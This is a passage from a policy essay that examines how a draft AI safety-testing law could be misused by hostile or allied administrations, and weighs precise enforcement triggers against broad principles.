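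A hostile administration has no case if its critic ran the test and published the details. It could replace the technical staff with loyalists who declare the test incomplete, but the critic can show a judge the plan and the laboratory's report. If the critic did skip the test, officials can demand the full $200,000 but can't take the model offline. Their best option is the emergency clause. Ten days offline would cost the small company in the earlier example about $430,000, which it could survive. But the draft lets officials issue a second ten-day order on the eleventh day, so it needs a sentence forbidding a new order on the same facts.

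Hostile officials could also use existing laws against a developer, and careful drafting of the new one wouldn't prevent that. They might call the developer a supply-chain risk, restrict its exports or audit a charity that supports it. Congress could forbid other agencies to penalize a developer for skipping a test, but officials would give a different reason for acting.

The draft works worst when the administration is friendly to the developer. A developer allied with the president could skip the test and leave the gap in its list. If somebody complained, the agency could reply on day 60 that the evidence was inconclusive. A state attorney general could then try to take over, but clause 3 allows only the agency's staff to find a breach. That rule protects the president's critics from invented charges, but here it would also block a valid charge against an ally. To fix this, the law has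 to let a court appoint its own experts when a state brings the case.

The allied developer can avoid penalties in other ways. It can drop the test from its plan 60 days before a release without breaking a promise. It can publish a false entry that only an employee or the laboratory could expose. Officials can help by cutting the technical staff until nobody is left to investigate. A court can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, such as answering a complaint, but it usually can't dictate the answer. State attorneys general may be allies too, or may decide that a fine of $200,000 isn't worth a lawsuit. In the incentive formula, the draft lowers the penalty risk for a developer that keeps its promises more than it raises the risk for an ally that breaks them.

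### Do precise triggers age too quickly?

AI changes so fast that a precise rule may soon regulate the wrong thing. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare specific rules, such as a required testing protocol, with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems "safe and secure". They find specific rules easier to enforce but warn that these can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mostly with principles under close supervision and moving towards rules as regulators learn more.

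This objection is serious because a law that covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power will miss an equally dangerous model once developers learn to train it with less. Even the name of an office in a statute can go out of date, as happened with Section 7611.

But the recommendation depends on assumptions that political misuse weakens. Schuett and colleagues list seven, and none of them is that officials will treat critics and friends equally. One of the seven is that developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. Anthropic probably can, but a company with 140 days of cash may not be able to. They also accept that a regime with more rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

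A legislature can let broad principles govern what a regulator studies, asks and advises, while requiring a precise trigger for penalties. The regulator could then look into an unfamiliar danger immediately. It could still harass developers with demands for documents, which can be expensive to meet, so the law should also limit how much the regulator can demand without a judge's approval.

The conditions that trigger enforcement can also change as the technology does. The proposed jailbreak score compares a model with the tools already available, so the same result counts for less once weaker models can match it. The draft rule refers to the developer's current plan, which keeps the rule up to date but lets the developer promise less. For other technical details, an agency could update a list through public rulemaking, with changes applying to every developer after a delay, so it could not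 change the list in the middle of a case to catch one company.

A list of dangers can't include one that nobody has imagined, so the law needs an emergency power to cover it, and the trigger for that power will be vaguer than the rest of the law. Someone who expects such dangers soon can reasonably want the power to be broad, but has no reason to let an order under it last more than a few days without a judge's approval.
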